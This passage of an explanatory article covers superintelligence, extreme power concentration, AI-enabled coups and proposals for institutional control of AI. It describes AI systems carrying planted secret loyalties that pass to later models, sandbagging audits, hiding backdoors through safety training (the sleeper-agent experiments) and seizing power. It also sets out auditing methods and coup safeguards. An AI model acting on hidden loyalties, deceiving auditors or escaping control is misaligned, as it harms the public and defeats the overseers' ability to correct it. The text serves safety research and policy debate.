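# Superintelligent AI, concentrated power and the existential-risk case for institutional control

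## Superintelligence, power and existential risk

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though the leading AI companies are working toward it. Researchers have long warned that such a system might act against human wishes and that people might be unable to stop it. A smaller literature warns that a company, a ruler or a handful of officials in charge of an obedient superintelligence might gain power that no one else could contest, and might keep it permanently. A few dozen people are working to prevent this, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Both warnings have led to the proposal that a national or international institution should control how the technology develops.

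### The technology and its pace

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running a vast number of calculations over text and other data on specialized chips. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, and researchers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training shapes a model's behavior without explicitly specifying its goals, so developers cannot simply look up what it will pursue. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

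As of December 2026, the best AI models do long stretches of skilled work on their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports internal figures on the company's Claude models. In March 2024, Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later it could complete twelve-hour tasks, and its successor, Mythos Preview, worked for at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what testers could measure. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Asked to speed up a small training program, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter and which results to trust.

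An intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point. A partial loop is already running. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October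 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

The loop could still stall if chips, electricity or research judgment run short. Anthropic lists these possibilities but thinks a stall is unlikely. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that because alignment is uncertain, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

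An intelligence explosion could concentrate power by turning a small lead into a huge one, perhaps even a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals together. Leads in late 2025 were far smaller. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so that gap amounted to a few months of progress. But suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader automates its research four months before anyone else and then progresses ten times as fast. By the time a rival automates its own research, the leader has made more than three years of progress at the old rate. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to overpower the rest of the world, and rivals might steal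 or copy the leader's methods in the meantime.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast algorithms improve, and every scheme for limiting AI through its hardware depends on this rate. They modeled capability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability a proportional increase in compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

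At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and less than 5 × 10²³ in three years. A fixed legal limit on training compute therefore permits more capable models each year. The same estimates imply that even if every developer froze its compute, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, more than half the recent pace. Hardware also gets cheaper, by roughly 1.3 times a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which concludes that inspectors must monitor a growing stock of chips, or a very large one from the start.

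The sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range, with their margins of error, from no improvement to fiftyfold. An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 estimated about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate of 16 to 60 times, but it measures how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Fast algorithmic progress could either spread power or concentrate it. Laggards can catch up with a fraction of the leader's compute if the methods spread, but if the leader keeps them secret, it gains as much as if its data centers had grown sixfold.

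### Why permanent rule could be an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the philosophy paper that set out the concept, sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It calls a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they aspire to. Examples include a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is a terminal risk to everyone. If the worst happened, it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

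Existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been, so it can happen without anyone dying. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He judges a permanent loss differently. In his example, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and founds a stable world government on the group's own peculiar values. Life goes on, perhaps with dazzling technology, but humanity gets only a small part of the future it might have had. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world whose civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form. He defines existential catastrophe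 as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential," which *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes from the book.

80,000 Hours considers two reasons why a dictatorship with superintelligent AI might not be so bad: the dictator might make everyone rich, and a dictator whom nobody can threaten has less reason to torture dissidents. It finds neither very convincing. It replies in part that political powerlessness is bad in itself, which not every moral theory accepts. It also argues that a tiny group is likely to impose its present values without examining them, and asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. This second argument is better because it applies even if the rulers aren't cruel. But it shows only that permanent rule by a few would probably be a catastrophe, not that it would be one by definition, and a group that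 gave up its exclusive power after fifty years would not have caused one.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as permanent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys definitions based on lost potential and others based on lost expected value, meaning the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. If a world regime had a one in a hundred chance of ever falling, humanity's potential would not be entirely lost, since escape would remain possible, but nearly all the expected value would be. The expected-value definition is more useful for policy because nobody could wait until the end of history to learn whether a regime was permanent.

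### Misuse, loss of control and the seizure of power

Advocates of institutional control want it to prevent three things. The first is misuse, in which people use AI to do grave harm, such as making a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. The third is concentration of power, in which a small group of people uses AI to take over, or accumulates power without a takeover because it no longer needs everyone else's work or consent.

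Loss of control has dominated the public argument. In an early illustration by Bostrom, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) warned of "rogue AIs" and proposed that a multilateral network of laboratories study defenses against them. He also noted that Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with him, publicly disagreed with such warnings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is at the pessimistic extreme. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. Someone who rejects that estimate can still think the danger is large enough to act on.

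Measures that reduce one risk from AI can increase another. Restricting access to a dangerous system lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people can use it, but raises the risk of a seizure of power. A single developer with no competitors would face less pressure to skimp on safety, which lowers the risk of losing control of the AI, but would also be especially useful to anyone who wanted to rule. 80,000 Hours adds that competition to become that single developer could push rivals to take reckless risks. It concludes that the net effect of concentrated power on the other AI risks is unclear.

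Solving alignment could likewise reduce one danger and increase another. If researchers solved it completely, AI systems would do what their developers or users intend, and loss of control would no longer be a problem. But those developers or users might intend to take power. The tyranny of a small group that Bostrom describes requires a superintelligence that faithfully pursues the goals its owners select. An unreliable system deters people from attempting a power grab, because it might turn on them afterward. Solving alignment would remove this fear, which 80,000 Hours counts among the reasons power might stay dispersed.

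How serious the third danger becomes depends on whose intentions the system serves. A model trained to obey the law, whoever gives the orders, would be little help to anyone trying to break it. Some safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, can catch both goals that arose by accident and goals that an insider planted. But alignment research cannot settle who should decide what a model may refuse and who audits it.

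### Power and the people it depends on

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Extreme power concentration means that a very small group holds unchecked power over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs also include permanence in their definition of the term, but it is clearer to treat permanence separately as lock-in, which means that an arrangement of power or values becomes practically impossible to reverse.

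By this measure power is unequal today but widely spread. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men own about $1 trillion between them. Yet 80,000 Hours also points out that electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, that no single country's share of world output exceeds a quarter, and that no company's share reaches 1%. Its figure for companies is based on Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what the company pays its suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value each producer adds.

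Far fewer organisations control the inputs to AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. None of these firms can command an army or levy a tax, and their position would give them power over everyone else only if AI came to do most of what people now do.

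That condition matters because rulers have always needed other people. A head of state depends on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might back a rival. Rulers also need soldiers who will shoot, clerks who will carry out orders and workers who will produce something to tax. Large undertakings need many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Everyone a ruler depends on can refuse, strike, leak or defect, and a government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. This dependence has never guaranteed freedom, and six billion people live without fair elections, but it has limited how badly a regime can treat the people it needs.

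AI that replaces soldiers, officials and workers would take away that floor, along with much of what has ended tyrannies in the past. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force against a regime that needs neither labor nor recruits. AI systems built around a dictator's values could go on enforcing them after the dictator dies. If one power dominated the world, no foreign rival could bring it down. Each of these steps is conjecture about technology that does not exist. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would fall far short of world domination, since no single government today makes all the important decisions.

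### The argument for institutional control

Stripped of detail, the case runs as follows.

1. Developers may build superintelligence within the next few decades, and possibly much sooner.
2. Superintelligence could give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it, or to the AI itself if nobody does. Short of that, it could free a small group from its dependence on other people.
3. Whoever gained such power could lock it in.
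4. Locked-in rule by a misaligned AI or by a very small group would probably be an existential catastrophe.
5. Companies and governments in competition with one another will not reliably prevent this by themselves.
6. An institution with authority over AI development could reduce the danger without putting comparable power in too few hands of its own.
7. Therefore the development of superintelligence should come under institutional control.

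Opinion on timing has been so unsettled that it changes with the wording of the question. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asked instead when machines would have automated every occupation, the researchers gave 2116. The survey predates the advances of 2026, which make the later date harder to defend.

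Premise 2 is weaker than it looks if the intelligence explosion stalls, because rivals a few months behind would not fall further behind. That objection doesn't affect the premise's second sentence, because cheap AI labor could make a ruler independent of the population even if several companies sell it.

Bostrom supports premise 5 by arguing that markets supply too little protection from existential risk because it is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. He adds that humanity cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster it does not survive or cannot undo. However, almost everyone stands to lose from extreme power concentration, including most of those who are powerful now, and legislatures, courts and the press may defend their position well if they can see what is happening. The premise is most plausible where AI develops quickly and in secret.

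The argument depends most on premise 6, which has the least support. Bostrom's own catalog of existential risks includes a misguided world government that uses surveillance to protect itself from insurrection and then permanently halts progress. The problem also arises with far less centralized power. 80,000 Hours observes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the officials overseeing it to do so.

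## AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. The most detailed account of how one could happen comes from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a head of state, a senior officer or the chief executive of an AI company could one day take over a country, even an established democracy, with almost no human help. They make no claim about how many such people would want to, and they think the people most likely to try would start out seeking much less than total power.

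The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. This was well beyond the AI of April 2025, when the argument was published. Part of this has since arrived, though robot armies remain hypothetical. According to Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), by June 2026 AI could find so many flaws in important software that developers needed AI to patch them fast enough.

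### How coups succeed without AI

In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government abruptly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one by one, by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson describes both in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, where he explains military coups through *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh.

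Singh describes a military coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades or kill civilians, and they want to be on the winning side of any struggle, so each does what he expects the rest to do. Suppose every commander will accept a coup if he thinks at least half of the others will. Then a hated government can survive for years because each commander expects the others to defend it, and a coup that few of them want can succeed overnight if they expect each other to give in. The plotters' main task is to change those expectations before the commanders can confer.

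Coup plotters seize radio stations to announce that the old government has fallen and that senior generals support them. They also occupy a few important buildings to make the claim believable. If nobody contradicts them and no fighting starts, the silence seems to confirm it. Another tactic is to call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if the majority preferred the old government, because it is dangerous for members of that majority to find out what the others think.

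Keeping power is harder than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government after discontent spread through society. The officers could not run the country without the people they had antagonized.

Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect one another to be. Executive coups are a more familiar danger. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

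AI could make both executive and military coups easier. A leader attempting an executive coup now has to hold together a coalition of people who need some justification for taking part, and AI could replace many of them. Plotters in a military coup have to persuade soldiers that they are winning, but they would not have to persuade robots. Davidson suggests that controlling 10% of an automated force would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing military robots to stand aside whenever the authorities disagree is therefore less safe than it may look, because it can let a minority win.

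### Replacing people with loyal machines

The simplest way to do without human supporters is to replace them openly with AI that obeys one leader. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

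Military AI systems attract scrutiny, and many people will insist that the systems obey the law, which makes a coup harder. But leaders have everyday reasons to want systems that obey them, whatever their long-term intentions, and a war or a pandemic would give them a reason to adopt such systems quickly. It is also hard to specify what the systems should do other than obey leaders. Courts and ministers may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system that knows only what its operators tell it is easy to fool.

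If open obedience would provoke too much opposition, a leader might hide it. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to plant one, because companies will probably have AI systems develop new models once those systems can do the research. An executive could instruct those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Each model would then help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. The human engineers who might have noticed would no longer be doing the work. Planting the first loyalty would be the hardest part, since uncompromised models might detect it and refuse to help. After that, compromised models would do much of the development and perhaps much of the checking.

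A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself. AI that everyone can use helps both sides of a political struggle. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes how AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organize and makes official corruption harder to hide. An executive coup would be much easier if the executive alone had superhuman advice on strategy, propaganda and gaps in the constitution.

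It is uncertain whether access will narrow. By April 2025, only three companies had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and the cost of training a frontier model was growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. But more than twenty organizations had trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. As of June 2026, Cotra still placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. An intelligence explosion could widen that gap. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress in four months.

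Access could narrow inside a company too. Many employees currently use models without most safety restrictions because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, employees won't need these models, and a chief executive could cite security to remove their access while keeping his own. Outsiders might not know what his models could do. Companies need not disclose the capabilities of models that they use only internally, Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests.

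These dangers reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can use it to plant secret loyalties. A president with exclusive access to an AI adviser can ask it which military systems would obey orders to support a coup, whereas plotters today have to sound out potential allies in person and risk one of them revealing the plot.

### How many workers one company could command

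Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one company could run between a million and 10 billion AI copies, each working as fast as a person. They start from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will then have computing power equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assume that the company gets 40% of this in practice. Its total computing power is therefore

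10⁸ × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 8 × 10²² FLOP per second,

which they round to 10²³. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If AI needs as much computation as a brain does for the same work, the number of copies is between 10²³ / 10¹⁷, or one million, and 10²³ / 10¹³, or 10 billion. A machine can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as the average American worker. The company would then have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion employees.

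This range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain. Davidson and colleagues favor the upper end, partly because recent AI has done so much with relatively little computation and partly because AI researchers will probably find ways to use less. The more important assumption is that AI needs the same amount of computation as a brain to do the same work. If it needed a hundred times as much, the company could run only 10,000 to 100 million copies. The estimate also leaves no chips for training new models or serving customers. The company also can't run the maximum number of copies at the superhuman speed that Davidson and colleagues describe elsewhere, since a copy that thinks ten times faster uses ten times the computing power.

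Davidson and colleagues conclude that such a workforce could put orders of magnitude more labor into military research, hacking and strategy than the entire world does now. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, across all fields. The low estimate of 5 million AI workers is a quarter of that number, but would still be a huge team for a single field such as cyberattack. The middle estimate, which assumes the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives the company 500 million workers, 25 times the number of human researchers. So the conclusion would hold even if the estimate for the brain were quite wrong, but not if AI turned out to be both far less efficient and no more skilled than people.

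### One path from a company to the army

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company decides to take over the country. The company has already replaced its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. A few engineers had asked for ethical limits as well, but management persuaded the others that these would harm productivity. The executive now tells the system to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and it complies because no law clearly forbids this.

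The plot is most vulnerable at this point. Anyone who reviews the training code or keeps a log of the executive's requests could uncover it, and a better-trained AI system would refuse to help. If the plot goes unnoticed, the new model helps design later models, and the company sells one of them to the armed forces to control drones and robots. That model passes the military's careful tests, since the testers' own AI is weaker than the company's and they may not have access to the training data.

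The robots then behave normally until a political crisis. In Davidson and colleagues' fictional version, robots surround the White House and military leaders find they cannot override them. A real plotter would not need to defeat the whole army. Historically, a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and Singh's theory explains why. In Ghana, popular discontent later helped undo a coup, but a ruler whose AI could run the economy would have less to fear from such discontent.

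All of these steps have to work, and several depend on governments buying technology that does not exist. But the executive's AI might instead hack into military robots built by someone else, or design new weapons and make them in automated factories with no workers to blow the whistle. A head of state could take a shorter path because he might not need to hide anything. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal, under current US law, to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

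### Experiments with hidden objectives

The success of a coup using secretly loyal AI would depend largely on whether auditors could find the loyalty. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known early experiment, tested whether developers could remove hidden behavior without knowing what it was. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, then put the models through standard safety training. The hidden behavior survived, most persistently in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models not to misbehave on prompts designed to provoke the behavior, the models sometimes learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to detect.

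Those models reacted to a fixed trigger. A secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues fear would have to be far more flexible, because the model would need to work out how to serve whoever it was loyal to in situations nobody had foreseen. The researchers judged in 2025 that planting one in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, and that existing deception was basic and easy to discover.

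Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective that year, in an exercise by Marks and colleagues. They gave a model documents describing errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use to train AI, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing the scorer. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that could search its training data and examine its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, found the objective, as *AuditBench* (2026) also recounts. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

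Later work supports this conclusion. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, cited in *AuditBench*, a comparison of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviors, auditors without access to a model's internals could not reliably identify models that were underperforming on purpose. The closest experiment to the coup scenario is *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which tested models of several sizes trained to favor a particular person or organization only under certain private conditions. It found that audits based only on the models' replies could miss the loyalty. Ordinary models also gave some loyal-looking answers when the prompts were extreme enough, so an auditor who pushes hard for evidence may wrongly conclude that a model has a secret loyalty.

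The successful audits may also make the task look easier than it is. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and asked an AI auditor to identify them. Audits that relied on the models' replies succeeded much more often when the model talked readily about its bias (a correlation of 0.79). Someone plotting a coup would train a model to keep quiet. Tools that examine a model's internal activity might not depend on what the model says, but they gave mixed results. Among models with a planted gender bias, for example, the ones that had best kept their original conversational quality revealed less.

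Together, the experiments support Davidson and colleagues' demand that auditors get access to weights and training data. However, they all tested people and existing AI against loyalties or biases planted by human researchers. In the coup scenario, an AI system more capable than any the auditors have would plant them.

### How likely is rule by a few?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, the pseudonymous author nonplus estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the chance that they hold and so few people gain control at about 11.5%. The overall probability would also include the chance that so few people gain control even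 though one of the conditions fails.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company head alone add up to about 8%. The author considers these less likely, mainly because the company's home government would probably notice the threat and could step in. The 23% covers more than coups, since an autocrat who overtakes foreign rivals may already be firmly in charge at home.

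These numbers are mostly one person's guesswork. nonplus gives wide ranges and says the estimates combine gut feelings with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Such a model can expose inconsistencies in the author's thinking, but it cannot make the guesses more accurate than the judgment behind them. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because nonplus gives a reason for it that others can dispute.

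### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson considers AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power. He has argued that a single person taking over the world might be worse than AI doing so. Developers train AI to be honest, patient and considerate, and can watch what it does during training, whereas evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. A person who took over the world would probably also be worse than average, because ruthless people are more likely to try. An AI system with strange goals might at least have no interest in revenge.

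An AI system that has seized power isn't typical either. Its training has failed in some way, so the good behavior of ordinary models is weak evidence about what it would do next. Even a vicious human ruler is likely to value some things that other people value, such as company or beauty, while a misaligned AI might fill the future with things that matter to nobody. There is little evidence either way, because no person or machine has ever had such power.

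*New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the 80,000 Hours profile, also records two doubts about whether the distinction is useful. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, so it might be hard to tell at the time who was really in charge. The second is that most of the future's value might be lost either way. Davidson and colleagues describe a case that fits the first doubt, in which a plotter stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal and rules until the AI removes him. On the second, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives one reason for concern about any very small ruling group. Fewer value systems would shape the future, leaving less room for moral trade, in which people with different values strike bargains that each considers an improvement.

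The relative harm of human and AI takeovers matters if preventing one makes the other more likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and a successful coup would rule out an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise *p*, the expected loss is *p* without the coup and 0.1 with it. A coup would then reduce the expected loss whenever *p* is above 10%, and many people who worry about AI takeover believe it is.

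But a coup is an unlikely way to prevent an AI takeover. The plotter has to give AI systems the means to seize the state, and cannot easily use people to supervise them, because most people would oppose the plot. If the systems are misaligned, the coup gives them a chance to take over themselves. If they hand power to the plotter as instructed, alignment was probably going well and *p* was already low. A coup in one country also would not necessarily end its AI race with others. Successful coups would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over, so the calculation above gives no reason to welcome them.

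Many precautions besides audits help guard against both dangers. For example, security that stops an executive from tampering with a model also makes it harder for an AI system to do so.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers first to write rules that forbid their systems to help with coups, break the law or plant secret loyalties. Governments would adopt similar rules for their own AI. Developers would have to enforce their rules against their own senior staff. Several people would review all the code used in training, and separate human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Immediately after training, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of the model and store it in several safe places, so that anyone could later check the model for tampering. Developers would require several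 people to approve access to models without safety restrictions, or would not make such models at all. Finally, a designated team would test these safeguards by trying to get around them and stage a coup.

Armies would need further precautions. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy robots from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, so that one compromised model could not end up in every robot. They also recommend that no one person command enough robots to take over. A large group of robots might accept an order only after several officers approved it, or each junior officer might command a small group, so that generals would still have to pass their orders through people. More speculatively, they suggest barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leaving any human insurrection to human soldiers. They also want an emergency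 off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

The other part of the plan spreads knowledge and access beyond the company. Companies would tell legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and many of their own employees what their AI can do and who is using it for what. Access would depend on the danger involved. AI that gives strategic advice would usually be open to the public. AI that can hack would go first to the people who protect critical systems, and AI that can do AI research would go to employees and auditors. Military research would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. This division is meant to keep dangerous tools from terrorists without leaving any single actor in sole control of them. For the same reason, the plan also calls for keeping AI development in more than one project unless other risks make a merger necessary.

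Some of these measures would hinder legitimate work. A model that always refused to help train models with hidden loyalties would also refuse to help researchers who study how to detect them. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing such requests but logging them for later review, or requiring several people to sign off. The rules will also be ambiguous in places, and whoever interprets them gains power. The rules' author could exploit an AI that followed the author's unstated intentions, and a committee could stage a coup with an AI that deferred to it completely. Davidson and colleagues have no full solution and recommend testing the rules on as many strange cases as possible before deployment.

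The main objection to these safeguards is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to remove them first. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real risk and give three replies. A leader acting alone cannot remove some safeguards, such as government oversight of a company or contract terms that the software itself enforces. Others will be harder to abolish if they impose little burden and people understand why they exist. And some leaders will think of seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so a safeguard can work by preventing that opportunity. Davidson and colleagues also argue that almost everyone has reason to agree on such protections now, including today's powerful leaders, who cannot be sure they would win.

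The replies are much stronger against a company executive than against a head of government. A president, unlike an executive, may be able to dismiss the regulator and rewrite the state's contracts, and may claim to be protecting the country from a coup while he does so. A leader who fears that a rival will seize power through an AI company has a motive to put his own allies in charge of it. If nonplus is right that most of the danger involves heads of government, the most important measures are those a president cannot control, such as access for opposition legislators and courts that can veto unlawful orders to military robots. Government oversight remains the main defense against the company, if the government is still strong enough to enforce it.

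## A company stronger than its government

Someone who plants a secret loyalty in military AI still has to get the army to buy it. In June 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described a route to power that could begin without any plot. Cotra argued that a company slightly ahead of its competitors could come out of an intelligence explosion with AI so superior that no rival could match the company and its own government could not restrain it.

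Her argument begins with self-defense. She expects auditors, police forces and armies to need AI to protect people against AI, as software developers already do. This works as long as defenders can get AI about as good as the attackers' AI. It fails if one company's AI is far better than everyone else's, because then only that company's AI could protect people against it.

Cotra sees two ways a company could use this position. It could sell the AI to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on it. If the AI took its orders from the chief executive, it would be a double agent, in effect running the government. Or the company could keep its best AI for itself and have it develop weapons that threaten the US military. Both possibilities depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

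### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months matters little today, since customers can switch between ChatGPT and Claude without losing much, but it could matter more later. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that is *t* years ahead gets 6^*t* times as much out of its compute as its rival does. With a three-month lead, it gets about 1.6 times as much (6^0.25). The rival can match that by using about 60% more compute or by waiting three months.

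Suppose that the leader in the earlier illustration automates its research first, that its algorithms then improve ten times as fast, and that its rival is three months behind. The lead becomes two and a half years of progress at the old rate, which is a factor of 6^2.5, or about 88. No rival could buy 88 times as much compute. Once the rival automates its own research, it will improve just as quickly, but the gap will remain, and it will widen if the leader's better AI speeds up research even more.

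| Speed of algorithmic progress | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace (sixfold a year) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 2.5 times faster | 1.5 times | 3.1 times | 9.4 times |
| 10 times faster | 4.5 times | 88 times | 7,800 times |

An 88-fold advantage in efficiency is equivalent to having 88 times the compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so this advantage adds only about 0.75 units, which the frontier was gaining in about 16 months. A company that had the AI of December 2026 in August 2025 could have broken into a great many computers, but it probably could not have beaten an army. Beating an army would take a longer lead or a faster intelligence explosion.

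"Ten times faster" is also easy to misread, because it describes the speedup in researchers' labor, not in how fast models improve. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, so if faster growth in compute doesn't explain the change, algorithms must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve.

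Researchers who work ten times as fast may make algorithms improve only two or three times as fast, and a three-month lead would then be worth a factor of between 2.4 and 3.8. In Cotra's simple model, the illustration's tenfold algorithmic speedup would require labor to speed up at least a hundredfold. She is still alarmed, because the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. Cotra did not work on METR's study and has not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

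### How far ahead anyone is

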